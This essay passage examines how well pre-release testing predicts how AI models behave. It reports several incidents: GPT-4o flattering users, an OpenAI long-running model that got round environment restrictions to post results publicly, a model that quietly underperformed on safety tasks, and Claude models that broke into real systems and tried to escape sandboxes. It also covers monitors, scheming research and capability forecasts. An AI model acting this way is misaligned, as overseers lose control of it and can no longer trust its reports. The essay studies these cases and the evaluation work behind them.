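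Investigators also found the causes of two earlier accidents, and in one of them the cause was visible in the design. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. Someone who knew this could have predicted trouble without testing the car on the road.

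The other accident would have been much harder to foresee. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. It dragged her about 20 feet as it did so. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

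Staged release helped in each of these cases because the company had at most a few thousand cars to correct or withdraw. It also produced the injury records that test driving could not. But each stage provides evidence mainly about conditions like those it included, and a company may not encounter a city-wide power cut until it has thousands of cars on the road.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

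Language models can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so there is less time to learn from the early stages of a release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not prevent this.

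OpenAI knew the full training recipe and had the weights. Before release, it ran its usual automated tests, safety tests and trials by expert staff, and compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

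None of the release tests measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The user trial was especially weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, because people often like a model that agrees with them. A trial with a thousand times as many users would have measured their preferences more precisely, but it still wouldn't have measured sycophancy.

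By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This explanation is likely but not established, because OpenAI did not report retraining the model without each change to see which mattered.

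OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over this kind of behaviour even if user trials look good. These changes help with the next flattering model, but they only work for behaviours that someone has thought to test for.

### A model that did not give up

In 2026, OpenAI built a model that could work on its own for very long periods and that disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It first gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model's work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved in unwanted ways that had not shown up in tests before release.

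Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one exercise, a user told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its environment, then posted the results publicly. In other cases, each action looked acceptable by itself, and only the whole sequence showed that the model was evading a control.

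Length alone makes such failures harder to catch, because small risks add up. If a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, a one-hour test will almost always show no violations, but a 100-hour task has a 9.5% chance of including one. The hourly risk may also grow during a task. OpenAI found that the failures happened partly because its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember made them behave better.

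OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that examines an entire task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It also found that models with better results on the new tests behaved more safely in use, so tests based on real failures had some predictive value. However, a few weeks of limited use is a short record for a model whose problems appeared only in long tasks.

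### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Tests can also stop a model from being released. OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In late September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

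OpenAI knew to look for this because the long-running model had already done things it was not authorised to do. The company had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before its own staff can use it. The cancellation counts as a success for testing because the results changed the decision. Nobody can check the prediction behind it, because the model never went into general use, and OpenAI has not published a cause. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December tests, so a fault in one version may be little help in predicting how its successor behaves.

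Testers can find a difference in behaviour without finding its cause. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without saying so. The company said it had not found the exact cause.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test required a model to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. The instructions described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the models connected.

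Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had regularly described their surroundings as simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged that the behaviour was misaligned, because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercises.

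Anthropic had the weights, the training recipe and complete records, but its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this serious. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Such conditions were rare. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 records in which a model might have had internet access, and found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. A random sample of 1,000 of those records would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case of similar severity.

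Replaying the records also showed that a single run can be misleading. In one run, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as a real company. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

Anthropic then built simulated scenarios based on the conditions of the incidents. The table shows, for each of five of its models, the share of runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action during an exercise, and the share in which it tried to get out of a restricted environment during other programming work.

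| Model | Severely harmful action in an exercise | Attempt to leave a restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The order of the models depends on the scenario, just as the activity of the two strains of mice depended on the cage. Someone who saw only the last column would think Mythos 5.1 extremely safe. Anthropic warns that the absolute figures are probably too high, because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

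The investigation found no single root cause, but it found a training decision that probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises with impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out, and it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, adding extra impossible-task exercises reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best. Anthropic now says leaving them out was a mistake.

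OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o was similar. Both companies had a weak warning before release and stronger evidence that people liked the new version. We can't conclude that developers should act on every warning this weak, because nobody has counted the releases that caused no trouble despite such a warning.

The behaviour did not depend on the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions, this time after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Isolating the test environments properly would have prevented the four incidents, as Anthropic says, but it would have left the behaviour undiscovered for longer.

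### Forecasting the length of tasks that AI can complete

Developers and outside researchers also predict what future models will be able to do. The best-known measure for this is the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that the longest horizon of a public model was 27 hours.

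Different doubling times soon lead to very different forecasts. Starting from one hour in March 2025, they give these horizons for November 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the estimate of March 2025) | 7 hours |
| 4.4 months (the pace during 2025) | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months (the estimate of November 2026) | 47 hours |

The seven-month trend's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. The middle row uses the 135-day figure from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and comes much closer. The extrapolation was wrong because it relied on a rate measured over six years, when more recent models were already improving faster.

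Other forecasts were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March she called this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and raised her forecast to more than 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours measured in November are closer to her first forecast. The comparison isn't quite fair, since METR had changed to harder tasks, but it shows that a correction made after one surprising result can also be too large.

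Part of the difficulty is measurement. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 collection that take people eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects all models equally changes every horizon but not the rate of growth.

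Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the tasks in a collection cluster in such an easy range, the horizon can rise quickly without the models improving much.

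Other measurements, mostly in related fields, also suggest that progress has accelerated. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling about every 4.7 months, with recent models ahead of even that trend, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found faster progress, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Applying the 3.6-month figure to legal advice or nursing would extend the trend to tasks that nobody has measured in this way.

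OpenAI was surprised when its long-running model spent an hour getting round a restriction. A perfect forecast of the time horizon would not have predicted this either, because the trend implied only that models would soon work on a task for many hours.

### What today's models show about the next ones

Apollo Research tests models for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo has shifted its priority to studying how scheming arises as training changes, for example when reinforcement learning uses longer tasks.

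The cases above are good evidence for this view. Anthropic gave its models a score for biased reasoning, where lower is better. The average reached about 5.9 among models up to Opus 4.6, then fell to 2.4 for Mythos Preview. A forecaster who extended this trend would have expected still lower scores from later models, but Opus 4.8 scored roughly 4.5 and Mythos 5 about 4. The next models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, scored below 2. Changes in the training recipe probably explain much of this movement, and earlier scores contain no information about changes that developers have yet to make. Emergent misalignment is another example, since it was nearly absent in weaker models.

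Apollo also expects the tests to become less informative as models get better at recognising them. It has found that models appear more aligned when they reason about oversight.

The word "cannot" is too strong if it covers every kind of prediction, because researchers have used small language models to forecast the average scores of large ones to within a few percentage points. The recklessness in the cybersecurity incidents was also a more severe form of behaviour that Anthropic had already described in earlier models. Nobody predicted the incidents from those descriptions, but they gave developers a reason to test for reckless behaviour under harder conditions.

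Apollo itself still relies on evaluations to generate hypotheses about how current training methods affect behaviour, and to separate patterns that recur across many models from the quirks of one. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two months after the change of priorities. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers now need access to more than a model's answers.

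The case for evaluations is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to release its current model, where the next generation matters less. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests this. To find out how well evaluations can also predict the behaviour of later models, developers could publish the score they expect from their next model on each behavioural test before they train it. Over several generations, the correct forecasts and the errors would show which behaviours people can predict from one model to the next.
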